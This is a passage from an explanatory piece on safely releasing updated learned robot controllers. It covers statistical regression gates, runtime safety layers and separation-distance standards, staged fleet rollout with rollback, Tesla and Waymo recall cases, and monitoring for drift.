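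Pairing removes only the variation that comes from the starting scene, so the other conditions must also be the same for both versions. In Yu's simulations, tests designed to promote a no-better candidate at most 5% of the time did so between 12% and 50% of the time when something affected only one version. On real robots, this could happen if the maker tests the version in service on Monday, somebody bumps the camera, and the maker tests the candidate on Tuesday. Alternating between the versions is safer.

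Repeated runs of one scene also provide less information than the same number of runs in different scenes. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) ran each scene three times and kept the three results together when calculating its margins of error. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, warn that the same problem affects trials that share resets or training runs.

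### Which version gets the benefit of the doubt

Many gates block a candidate only if it performs worse than the version in service by a statistically significant margin. This favors the candidate when the evidence is unclear, and it rewards makers for testing less, since a small enough test will hardly ever detect a significant drop.

Suppose both versions succeed in 27 of 30 episodes. The standard error of the difference is about 7.7 percentage points, so the results are still compatible with a true drop of nearly 13 points. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) compared controllers on a real robot arm in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*. One controller put a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 trials and another in 76%. The test did not detect a difference, but the researchers warn against concluding that the two are equally good. They calculate that, if those were the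 true rates, detecting the difference would require planning for about 500 trials per controller.

A safety gate should instead use a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the candidate is worse by at least a stated tolerance. The candidate passes only if the results are strong enough to reject that assumption. With the usual 5% error rate, the condition is roughly

observed drop + 1.645 × standard error < tolerance

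If both versions have a true success rate of 90% and the tolerance is five percentage points, each needs about 450 unpaired episodes for the candidate to have an 80% chance of passing. With a tolerance of two points, each needs about 2,800.

Allowing the observed score to drop by the full tolerance is a much weaker check than a non-inferiority test. Wang and colleagues tried a relaxed gate that accepted a drop of up to five points from the previous version, provided the candidate was also no more than five points below the original. With noise of 3.4 points, a candidate that is truly five points worse than its predecessor meets the first condition about half the time. A non-inferiority test on the same 200 episodes would require the candidate to score about 0.6 points higher than its predecessor. The relaxed gate suited their purpose of keeping a simulated controller improving, and it ended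 with about the same success rates as a strict gate, but it would be a poor way to protect people.

*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* shows that a claim of equivalence requires stronger evidence than a finding of "no detected effect". The study did not correct for the number of comparisons it ran. It says that a correction would widen every margin of error, which would leave its findings of "no detected effect" standing but could overturn its findings of equivalence.

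Statistics can't determine how much worse than the version in service a candidate may be. A few more crooked boxes per hundred may be acceptable in exchange for better parcel handling, but a few more collisions per hundred would be intolerable. Judging whether a candidate makes an already very rare harm more common takes far more evidence than these tests can supply.

### Stopping early without fooling oneself

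An ordinary test with a 5% error rate is valid only if the number of trials is fixed in advance and the result is checked once. Because hundreds of robot trials are expensive, a maker may want to run 30, look at the result, and add more if it is disappointing, but each further look is another chance for the candidate to pass by luck. Yu simulated applying McNemar's test after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200, and promoting the candidate as soon as the result was significant. Candidates that were no better were promoted 16% of the time. Restarting a gate after a failure causes the same problem. The 30-episode gate above misses a fall to 80% 43% of the time, and a maker who may try three times, with fresh episodes each time, gets that candidate through 81% of the time.

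Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. STEP, which Snyder and colleagues developed at the Toyota Research Institute and Princeton University, works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses an error rate, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials per version, such as 500.
2. The null hypothesis is that the candidate's true success rate is no higher than the incumbent's. The alternative is that it is higher.
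3. STEP spreads the 5% risk of a wrong verdict evenly over the 500 possible stopping points, allowing 0.01 percentage points for each.
4. Before any trials, a computer divides the possible results at each point into three regions: stop and declare the candidate better, stop and declare the incumbent better, or continue. It makes the stopping regions as large as it can without exceeding the risk allowed so far, even in the worst case, when the versions are equally good.
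5. The evaluator runs one trial of each version, checks which region the two success counts fall in, and repeats until STEP gives a verdict or the trials run out. If they run out first, there is no verdict.

A sequential test can detect a large difference in few trials. Snyder and colleagues compared an early and a later version of a towel-folding controller, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. Their method, STEP, needed only 19 trials of each version to detect the difference. With the maximum set to 500, it needed 23, so allowing for a long test adds few trials if the difference turns out to be large. On three simulated tasks, STEP needed a total of 392 trials per controller, against 554 and 578 for two earlier sequential methods. The 32% reduction from the second is the largest the researchers report. A fixed plan of 500 trials per task would have taken 1,500.

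STEP as published tests whether the candidate is better, which is too strict a requirement for every update, since an equally good candidate would pass at most 5% of the time. Such strictness can also lead to worse choices. In Yu's results, a gate that required a 12-point gain almost never promoted a worse controller, but the controllers it chose succeeded in 50% of held-out episodes, compared with 60% for taking the last one trained. The last controller in that series happened to be the best, which favoured taking it. A regression gate needs a sequential test of non-inferiority, and it should block the candidate if the trials run out before the test reaches a conclusion.

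### Partial credit and many candidates

A pass/fail score treats a robot that drops the box at the last moment like one that never moved. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to partial credit and to any other score with fixed limits. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of episodes, it multiplies the total by

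1 + ξ × (candidate's score − incumbent's score)

where scores run from 0 to 1 and ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the next pair gets. The method may adjust ξ using earlier results but not the pair about to be counted. If ξ is 0.5 and the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, the evidence grows by 10%. The test declares the candidate better if the total reaches 1 divided by the error rate, which is 20 for a 5% rate. If the candidate is no better, the total has no tendency to grow, and a theorem called Ville's inequality says that its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone looks. Adding the tolerance to every score difference turns this into a non-inferiority test.

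The researchers applied N-SCORE to existing results from five simulated and five real tasks, with six to eight levels of credit per task:

| | Fixed number of trials | STEP, pass/fail | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

In simulation, N-SCORE used 70% fewer trials than the fixed plan and 53% fewer than STEP. On real robots, it used 43% and 24% fewer, respectively. For one real task, cutting an apple, the comparison was still inconclusive after 50 pass/fail trials per controller, but scoring with partial credit produced a conclusive result after 29.

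A candidate can earn more partial credit on average and still finish the task less often, so a maker who cares about finished tasks should also test the completion rate. For safety, the margin may be the more useful score. A test on margins, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, would reflect the shrinking clearances that the flip rate misses.

A maker with several candidates has more chances of error, since seven versions make 21 pairs and each comparison could go wrong. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate equally among the comparisons. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) starts with a similar division, but when the evidence settles one comparison, it passes that comparison's share of the error rate to those still open. It also runs more trials on versions that are hard to tell apart. On real robots, the method needed up to 50% fewer trials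 than Bonferroni. But in one synthetic test with 20 controllers, the saving was under 2%, though AnyRank also settled a few more of the comparisons.

AnyRank leaves versions tied if the data can't separate them. After 5,106 trials of seven controllers, it had separated only the worst two from the rest. The method behind one public leaderboard ranked all seven, but its order had changed since trial 2,450. A maker choosing the best of many candidates should also retest the winner on fresh episodes. Yu estimates that the best of 27 scores, each based on 100 episodes, overstates the winner's true success rate by 9.8 points on average.

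### Checking each task

If success on one of the warehouse robot's 20 tasks falls from 90% to 50% and the others stay the same, the average falls by only two points. A gate that allows a five-point drop in the average would probably miss this decline, so a maker also needs to check each task separately.

*Learning to Compose* (2026) describes a gate that allows at most one lost success per task, and that rejected a candidate with two. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes one that checks a candidate's overall success and its individual skills, and discards the candidate if it has had too few chances to use those skills. This last rule keeps the version in service when there is too little evidence about the candidate, as a safety gate should.

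A cap on lost successes can still cause many false blocks. If a task has ten paired episodes and each run has an independent 90% chance of success, a candidate identical to the version in service has about a 23% chance of failing two or more episodes that the version in service passed. With 20 tasks, a gate that allows only one such loss per task would block almost every candidate.

Bonferroni would reduce the permitted error rate for each task from 5% to 0.25%. Holm's method, which *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) uses to compare 14 robot controllers, is slightly less strict. It tests the most significant result against 5% ÷ 20, the next against 5% ÷ 19, and so on. Both methods make false blocks rare but miss more regressions. With 30 episodes per task, the gate would block a candidate only if it had about seven fewer successes than the version in service, and it would catch a fall in success rate from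 90% to 80% only 10% of the time.

Retesting is often better. The maker can keep the three-fewer rule as a first screen and give any flagged task 200 fresh episodes per version, blocking the candidate only if it has at least ten fewer successes than the version in service. If the two versions were identical, about three of the 20 tasks would need a retest, and the chance of a false block would fall from 95% to about 15%. The gate would still catch a fall in one task's success rate to 80% in 53% of cases, almost as often as before. The maker fixes the second test in advance and counts only the new episodes, so the retest avoids the flaw of adding trials until the result looks right.

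If the gate requires non-inferiority on every task, it needs no correction for multiple tests to keep bad candidates out, because a candidate that does badly on one task must still pass that task's test. But the gate can easily reject good candidates. If a candidate as good as the version in service has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has about a 1% chance of passing all 20. Raising that to 90% would take about 1,300 episodes per task for each version with a five-point tolerance, or 320 with a ten-point tolerance. The maker could reasonably choose ten points for each task and a much tighter limit for the average, since 320 episodes on each of 20 tasks gives 6,400 per version, enough when pooled to test for an average drop of about two points. Running that many episodes is feasible in a fast simulator, but seldom on real robots.

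## The view that a separate safety layer should hold the limits

Few makers can run thousands of real episodes for every update, and supporters of a separate safety layer think that protecting people shouldn't depend on running that many. They would put a small component between the learned controller and the motors to enforce the safety envelope.

This approach is attractive because each update would need little work. Engineers can't verify a network with billions of parameters, but they may be able to verify a component that only compares speeds and distances with limits, and retraining the controller doesn't change that component. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, argue that a maker therefore doesn't have to repeat the verification after changing the main controller. The maker of the warehouse robot could show once that the layer keeps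 the robot 50 centimetres away from people, and then retrain every week. The regression suite would still have to catch crooked boxes, but it would no longer be the main protection against injuries.

Hobbs and colleagues give an example of a safety layer that worked without anyone having to verify the main controller, in this case a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up.

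Engineers developed such layers with updates in mind. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) described a way to introduce new control software safely while a system is running, and demonstrated it on a process used in making computer chips. More recent papers apply the idea to learned controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends enforcing limits while the system runs because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still not feasible. In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando proposes treating a model's output as "a proposal, not a command" and giving a controller on the robot the final authority to stop it.

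Supporters of a separate safety layer think the main controller's quality still matters. Hobbs and colleagues say the layer should add to a maker's confidence in the main controller, not replace that confidence.

### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture has three parts: a main controller that does the work, a simpler backup controller that can bring the robot to a safe state, and a monitor that selects between them. One version runs through these steps many times a second:

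1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the robot would be, and how fast it would be moving, if it carried out the command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the robot to safety from there without breaking a limit.
4. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over.

The third step matters because a robot can be within its limits but no longer able to avoid breaking them. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the robot in states from which the backup can recover, which are only some of the states within the limits.

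Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems. For a balancing pendulum, they calculated the recoverable states from the equations of motion. For a wheeled rover, whose surroundings are too varied for that, they set limits on speed and distance from obstacles. They also ran the neural network in a separate virtual machine from the monitor and backup, so that a crash or late output from the network couldn't disable the safety functions.

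If engineers can certify only a small set of recoverable states, the backup will often take over when the robot is in no danger. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem for mobile robots by working out the set for the current situation and choosing among several backups. Their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and it protected a robot running a controller trained by imitation.

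This approach is harder to apply to legged robots. A rover can simply brake, but a two-legged robot that stops mid-stride with a box in its arms will probably fall, possibly onto someone. Its backup has to reach a stable stance first, so the backup is itself a walking controller and much harder to verify than a brake. Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that removes the need to verify the backup. It simulates a complete recovery before accepting each new command, and if it can't find one, the robot follows the last recovery that worked in simulation. This method requires an accurate model of how the robot moves.

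### Correcting each command

Switching to a backup is abrupt, and a robot that keeps switching back and forth wears out its motors. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive inside the safety envelope and zero at its boundary, and the layer accepts only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. At the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so h can't fall any further. If the controller's command fails the test, the layer replaces it with the closest command that passes.

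Suppose the warehouse robot is moving straight towards someone who is standing still, and must stay 0.5 metres away. Then h is the distance to the person minus 0.5, and it falls at the robot's speed. The inequality becomes

speed ≤ α × h

If α is 2 per second, the robot may move at up to 2 metres per second when it is a metre outside the limit and 0.5 metres per second when it is 25 centimetres outside, and it must stop when it reaches the limit. At 25 centimetres, the layer would reduce a command of 0.8 metres per second to 0.5 and leave a command of 0.3 unchanged.

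This assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. To allow for braking, engineers also subtract the stopping distance from h. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the maximum deceleration. A robot that can slow by 2 metres per second every second needs an extra 25 centimetres at 1 metre per second and an extra 1 metre at 2 metres per second.

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put a layer of this kind on π0.5 without retraining the model. They tested it in 1,600 simulated episodes in which obstacles stood near the target or in the arm's way. The share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. Without the layer, the arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the object it was meant to pick up. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The researchers observed that the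 layer could push the arm into positions rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones, where the model behaved erratically.

Nearly a third of the episodes still ended with a collision, although the paper proves that the gripper can't hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the layer has correctly identified and measured the obstacle. The layer does this with a vision-language model that names the most dangerous object and a second network that finds it in the image. The researchers attribute the remaining collisions mainly to errors at this stage, and some to parts of the arm that the layer doesn't protect. Only the final calculation is simple enough to verify, and the networks before it could get worse in an update, just as a controller could.

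*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) describes a newer method that applies the limits while the model is still generating its movements. On the same benchmark, the method avoided collisions in about 83% of episodes and completed about 82% of tasks. However, it gives up some of the separation between layer and controller, which was supposed to let a maker change one without re-examining the other.

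### How much distance the robot needs

Makers of industrial robots don't have to invent every limit themselves. The main safety standard for these robots, ISO 10218, has a new edition from 2025. According to IBF Solutions, its second part now includes the material on people and robots working together that used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. It covers three methods:

- **Hand guiding:** a person leads the robot by hand.
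- **Speed and separation monitoring:** the robot slows or stops as someone approaches.
- **Power and force limiting:** the robot can't press or strike hard enough to injure.

Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. ANSI lists clearer functional safety requirements and the division of robots into two classes among the main changes. IBF Solutions explains that requirements are lighter for the first class, which covers robots too weak to be a significant hazard.

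The scope of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach, so the maker of a household robot would need other guidance. Ando points out that existing standards don't settle how to make the safety case for an updated model.

Speed and separation monitoring shows how an update can undermine a layer without changing it. The robot has to start stopping while the person is still far enough away:

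required distance = walking speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot speed × reaction time + braking distance + allowance for measurement error

Suppose a person walks towards the warehouse robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot approaches at 1.0. The robot takes 0.10 seconds to react and another 0.30 seconds to stop, travelling 0.15 metres as it brakes. The maker allows 0.20 metres for measurement error. The maker then installs a more accurate perception model, which adds 0.05 seconds to the reaction time.

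| | Old perception model | New perception model |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot stops | 1.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.45 = 0.72 m |
| Robot moves before braking | 1.0 × 0.10 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.15 = 0.15 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowance for measurement error | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Required distance | 1.09 m | 1.22 m |

If the maker set the layer to act at 1.10 metres, that distance was enough before the update but is 12 centimetres too short after it. The shortfall takes up more than half of the 20 centimetres the maker allowed for measurement error. The maker can raise the setting to 1.22 metres, or keep it and limit the robot to about 0.86 metres per second, assuming the robot brakes equally hard from any speed.

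The delay can also come from the learned controller. Nesti and colleagues warn that neural networks sharing a processor can delay one another unpredictably, so a larger controller might slow an unchanged perception model. Heavier boxes could also lengthen the braking distance. The maker should therefore measure reaction time and braking distance again for every candidate, with all the software running and the heaviest permitted load, and use the worst results rather than the average. With a reaction time of 0.7 seconds, the middle of the range NVIDIA gives for its fixed cameras to detect a person, the same robot would need 2.65 metres of space.

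### Layers learned for one controller

Some limits, such as the point at which a grasp is about to fail, are hard to write as a formula. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) trained a neural network to detect that point for a robot arm that picks up sweets. They built a 3D replica of the workspace from 100 photographs and ran the arm's controller in it about 500 times per task, moving the objects and disturbing the arm so that about 40% of attempts failed.

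Their layer combines three scores at each moment: whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene resembles the training data, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. The network learned to predict the lowest combined score over the rest of the episode. If the prediction for a command is negative, the layer adjusts the command in small steps until the prediction is no longer negative or it has taken ten steps.

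With the TAIL-Safe layer, success on two tasks rose from between 20% and 25% to 100%, in 200 simulated episodes and 50 real ones for each task. One of the real results without the layer is 25% of 50 attempts, which would be 12.5 successes, so the published figures can't all be exact. The results apply only when objects are within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their usual positions. TAIL-Safe also treats an action as safe if the task is likely to succeed, which doesn't measure the risk of the robot hitting someone.

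A learned layer like this lacks a fixed layer's main advantage. TAIL-Safe predicts what one controller will do next, and uses that controller's own image-processing network to check whether a scene is familiar. Retraining can change both, so the maker would have to rebuild the layer for every candidate. That takes only about three hours, but the maker must then test both the new controller and the new layer. The layer also makes mistakes. It classed 0.84% of unsafe situations as safe, and some real grasps failed after the replica had predicted they would succeed.

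Poor perception limits other learned safety layers too. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares layers that receive the true positions of obstacles with layers that infer them from camera images. Those with the true positions consistently completed more tasks, with similar or fewer collisions. The image-based layers also reduced collisions, but still had many on two tasks.

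### A shield that stopped the robot

A safety layer can also prevent accidents by stopping the robot from doing anything. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, which also tests a release gate and a rollback rule, gives a candid example. The researchers ran each of six simulated tasks 50 times with their safety layer, or shield, on and 50 times with it off. They added unsafe commands, such as moving too fast or towards the edge of the workspace.

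| | Five one-armed tasks | Two-armed task |
|---|---|---|
| Violations the shield removed | 98.2% to 100% | 34.9% |
| Commands the shield discarded | 97.9% to 100% | 75.1% |
| Task success, shield off | 0% | 2% |
| Task success, shield on | 0% | 0% |

With the shield, the robot broke almost no limits on five of the six tasks because it hardly moved. The researchers had put a forbidden zone 10 centimetres across in the middle of the workspace, where the arm had to pass, and the shield widened it by 8 centimetres on every side. Whenever the arm was inside the widened zone, the shield replaced the whole command with zeros.

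The share of discarded commands is better evidence that the shield had paralysed the robot than the zero success rates are. The five one-armed tasks had no successes to lose, and four of them used untrained controllers. On the two-armed task, the loss was a single success in 50 episodes.

In the two-armed task, the shield monitored only the first arm, and 3,973 of 6,099 violations remained. A gate based only on how often the shield intervened might have rated the two-armed result higher, since the shield discarded fewer commands there.

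An earlier version of the evaluation didn't record task success, so its results could not have revealed the problem. A software error in that version also gave the shield a fixed default position instead of the arm's real one. The default lay inside the forbidden zone, so the shield blocked every command. The paper suggests two easy checks that would have caught these faults. The maker can confirm that the shield allows a movement already known to be safe and successful, and that the position the shield receives matches the one the robot reports.

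A release gate should therefore measure violations and completed tasks in the same episodes, with the safety layer switched on. It should fail a candidate that breaks no limits but moves no boxes, as well as one that moves more boxes by breaking limits. This isn't an unreasonable demand, since Hu and colleagues' layer improved both figures on average.

### Comparing margins and counting interventions

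An updated controller can finish as many tasks as the current one, break no limits, and still be more dangerous if it comes closer to breaking them. To detect this, the maker can record each episode's margin, which is the closest the robot came to breaking a limit, and keep the smallest margin for each scenario. Margins for distance, speed, force and balance need to be recorded separately, because a large force margin doesn't make up for passing too close to someone.

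In this example, the maker runs each version 100 times in each of three scenarios:

| Scenario | Smallest margin, incumbent | Smallest margin, candidate | Episodes with an intervention, incumbent | Episodes with an intervention, candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person crosses the aisle | 22 cm | 40 cm | 1 | 1 |
| Person stands behind the turning robot | 15 cm | 3 cm | 4 | 19 |
| Person reaches for the same shelf | 18 cm | 30 cm | 2 | 2 |

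A gate based on averages would count the candidate as safer, because the average of the three margins rises from about 18 centimetres to 24, even though the worst margin falls from 15 centimetres to 3, when somebody is standing behind the robot. Extra room in the aisle does not protect that person, so the gate should compare the worst cases, scenario by scenario. Both versions need the same number of runs, because the smallest of 100 margins will usually be lower than the smallest of ten. The smallest margin also varies by chance, so it helps to compare the incumbent with itself here too.

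The last two columns matter because a good layer can hide a bad controller. If the layer always stops the robot at the same distance, a good controller and a bad one can end up with similar margins, but the bad one will need more interventions. Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing different layers on the same controller by measuring how long each layer is in control and how much it changes the commands. A maker testing an update can instead keep the layer and its settings fixed and use these measures to compare the controllers.

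More interventions by the safety layer count as a regression even if nobody gets hurt. If the layer fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, then in the scenario with a person behind the robot, it would fail to protect the person about 4 times in 100,000 episodes with the incumbent controller and about 19 times with the candidate, because the candidate needs the layer almost five times as often.

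Frequent interventions can also lead people to switch the layer off. When engineers were developing the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots disable it. A warehouse manager whose robot keeps stopping for no visible reason might do the same.

The safety layer may intervene less often because it has stopped detecting a hazard or because the candidate is moving less, so fewer interventions don't always mean an improvement. In simulation, the maker can check by running both controllers through the same scenarios with the layer switched off. If the candidate then hits people that the incumbent avoided, the controller has become worse, even if the layer was preventing those collisions.

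## The view that updates should be released gradually and watched for drift

A simulated test can include only hazards that somebody thought of or that a search program found. The maker of the warehouse robot can simulate people reaching for shelves and boxes that slip, but one customer will lean a row of mirrors against the wall by the charging station, and another will let schoolchildren tour the building. Supporters of gradual release think tests will always miss some hazards, so they would install a new version on a few robots first, extend it to more if its record in service is good, and keep watching for drift once every robot has it.

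Kim reports a good test result that did not carry over to another simulator. The fine-tuned model that grasped nothing in ROBOGATE's 68 scenarios had succeeded in 97.65% of episodes on a popular benchmark in a different simulator. A hand-written controller passed all 68, so the scenarios were possible. But Kim's six other learned models also scored zero, and something about the set-up, such as the camera view, may have caused all seven to fail.

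Robots in service also produce far more evidence than a test building can. If 500 robots each move 200 boxes a day, they complete 100,000 real episodes a day, under each customer's lighting and around their staff. A maker who holds this view can still run a strict regression suite first, but would not treat a pass as sufficient reason to update all 500 robots overnight.

### From silent running to the whole fleet

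A cautious release of the new parcel-handling controller might go like this:

1. **Silent running:** on a working robot, the candidate receives the same sensor readings as the incumbent, and the software records the commands it would have given. Only the incumbent moves the robot.
2. **A few robots:** the candidate takes control of five robots, while others at the same sites keep the incumbent for comparison.
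3. **Larger groups:** the maker moves to 50 robots and then 200, if the results at each step meet conditions it wrote down beforehand.
4. **The whole fleet:** every robot gets the candidate, and the maker keeps the old version ready to reinstall.

Silent running exposes nobody to the candidate's mistakes. It can reveal commands that the safety layer would have blocked, commands that arrive too late, and situations in which the two versions disagree. It can't show what would have happened if the candidate had been in control. Suppose the candidate would steer left around a pallet, but the incumbent steers right. The next camera image comes from the right, where the candidate would not have gone, so its later commands in that episode are weak evidence of how it would have performed. The maker must also check that running a second controller on the same computer doesn't slow down the one moving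 the robot.

Five robots complete 1,000 episodes a day, more than twice the roughly 450 per version that a non-inferiority test with a five-point tolerance needs. But if all five work in one building, they share its floor, lamps and staff, so the maker learns less from their 1,000 episodes than from 1,000 spread over many sites. The maker would do better to pick five robots at random, each from a different building, and compare each with a robot in the same building that still runs the old controller.

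A small trial can easily miss an uncommon situation. Suppose the candidate mishandles a situation that occurs once in 20,000 episodes. If five robots complete 10,000 episodes in ten days, there is about a 61% chance that they never encounter it. The full fleet would encounter it five times a day. The maker should therefore end each stage after enough encounters with important hazards, such as 200 occasions when somebody stepped out in front of the robot, rather than just after ten days without incident.

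The maker also needs to write down the conditions for stopping before the first robot gets the update. It might stop the release at once if the robot strikes a person, and pause it if the safety layer intervenes twice as often per 1,000 episodes as it did with the old version at the same sites. Rollback, the return to the old version, can be automatic, as in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. It works only if the old version still runs, and the old controller may not be able to read the robot's maps if the update changed their format. Rollback also brings back any fault the update fixed, so the warehouse robot would start dropping parcels again.

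### Two updates that went wrong on the road

The best public records of regressions in service come from driverless cars, because American law requires manufacturers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Each report is the manufacturer's own account of what happened.

Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new firmware, which Gizmodo calls FSD 10.3, to drivers in the early-access programme for its Full Self-Driving Beta. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the update could break the communication between two chips when a car woke from a mode in which one of them sleeps. The video-processing neural networks then ran irregularly and could output negative speeds for nearby vehicles. Some cars sounded false collision warnings or braked for no reason. The fault was a regression, though retraining didn't cause it. A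 test that always began with both chips awake could not have triggered it.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a regression in 2025 that more closely resembles the side effects of retraining. Its cars have long had features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the 20 August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The new predictions sometimes triggered those features at the wrong time. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, because the software wrongly determined that they were in its way. An engineer who reviewed only the older features might have found nothing wrong.

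| | Tesla, 2021 | Waymo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 23 October, to early-access drivers | 20 August, broadly deployed by mid-September |
| First known sign of the fault | 24 October | 22 September |
| First action on the cars | 24 October: cancelled installations, switched off the affected features or restored older software | 5 November: began installing a corrected version |
| Correction on every affected car | by 12 November | 17 November |
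| Cars recalled | 11,728 | 3,067 |

Neither company knew of a collision caused by its fault. Tesla could respond within hours partly because its fault was obvious. The cars chimed and braked with a driver inside, and 39 customers complained within two days. Waymo's software doesn't register a fault when a car stops for a bus and then drives on. Waymo's monitoring flagged an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, but Waymo only later recognised it as the first known case. Its engineers identified the fault in October, while investigating why cars were passing school buses more often. By then the whole fleet was running the release, and police eventually issued 12 citations.

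The update may not have fully fixed the problem. Waymo said publicly that it believed the updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those could have involved cars still waiting for the update. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports another incident on 1 December, two weeks after the last car was updated, though it may have had a different cause.

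Waymo's 2026 recalls look more like gaps in what its driving system could handle than regressions. In April and May, its cars drove into freeway construction zones, six times in Phoenix and then seven times in one day around San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers systems produced from March 2022 to May 2026 and does not attribute the problem to a particular release. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooded roads, covers two generations of the driving system, which also suggests a shared weakness.

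Rollback can't fix a weakness that every earlier version also has. Waymo instead restricted where its cars could drive. It limited freeway driving in April until it had better information about planned closures, then limited it again in May. It began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The warehouse robot's maker could similarly keep the robot out of one aisle until a fix is ready.

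### Where drift comes from

A controller that never changes can still behave differently if the robot or the building changes, for example when the rubber on the gripper wears smooth, a camera mount works loose, or a customer has the floor polished. Going back to an older controller wouldn't help, and rerunning the suite in simulation wouldn't reveal the problem, because the simulated gripper is still new. One simple check is to have each robot lift the same reference box at the start of every shift and record how far the box slips. If it slips a little more each week on one robot, that robot's gripper is probably wearing out. If every robot in a building gets worse on the same day, somebody should check the building for changes.

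Small losses can also accumulate across releases, as with the updates that each added 10% to the time per box. If each of ten releases lowers the success rate by 2% of its previous value, the tenth has 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of the original rate. A robot that started at 90% would then succeed about 74% of the time. Each release could still pass its comparison with the version it replaces, because ruling out a two-point loss takes about 2,800 episodes per version.

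The maker can stop this by keeping a pinned baseline, an older version that it tests beside every candidate. If a candidate may be at most 2% below the incumbent and at most 5% below the pinned version, the first two releases in the example would pass, but the gate would block the third, which would be at 94% of the original. The relaxed gate that Wang and colleagues tried had a limit of this kind, measured from the original controller. The accumulated loss is also much easier to detect than any single step. With 100 episodes of each version, a one-sided test would detect the fall from 90% to 74% about nine times in ten.

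The maker has to keep the pinned controller itself, not just its score, because the old score can't be compared with new ones once anyone adds scenes to the suite or updates the simulator. At some point the robots will get a new gripper that the old controller can't operate, and the maker will need a new baseline. It should choose one deliberately, after comparing the old and new baselines on the older hardware. Replacing the baseline with every release would offer no more protection than comparing each update with the incumbent.

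A controller that keeps learning while it works is harder to monitor because there is no single release to test. If 500 robots each learn from their own mistakes, the maker soon has 500 different controllers. Failure counts from one robot are then weaker evidence about the others, and a robot can lose skills that it isn't using. For example, a robot that handles only soft parcels throughout December may forget how to place rigid boxes. Its December record would still look excellent, and the loss would not show until it handled a rigid box in January.

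The simplest remedy is to turn learning off on the robots, collect their recordings, and train one candidate centrally, so that anything learned from use goes out as an ordinary release. If a customer needs robots that adapt on site, the maker could save a copy of each controller every night, run it through the suite, and let the robot use it the next morning only if it passes. The maker could keep the version the robot arrived with as the fixed baseline.

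### Warnings during an episode

Some monitors try to predict that an episode is about to go wrong. FIPER, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, describe, looks for unfamiliar scenes and for indecision:

1. One small network with fixed random parameters processes the controller's internal summary of the camera image. A second network has learned to imitate the first on images from successful episodes. On familiar scenes their outputs agree, and on strange ones they usually don't.
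2. The controller proposes a batch of possible next movements for the same image. They may fall into a few tight groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, which is normal. If they scatter widely, the controller has no clear plan. FIPER measures the scatter as entropy.
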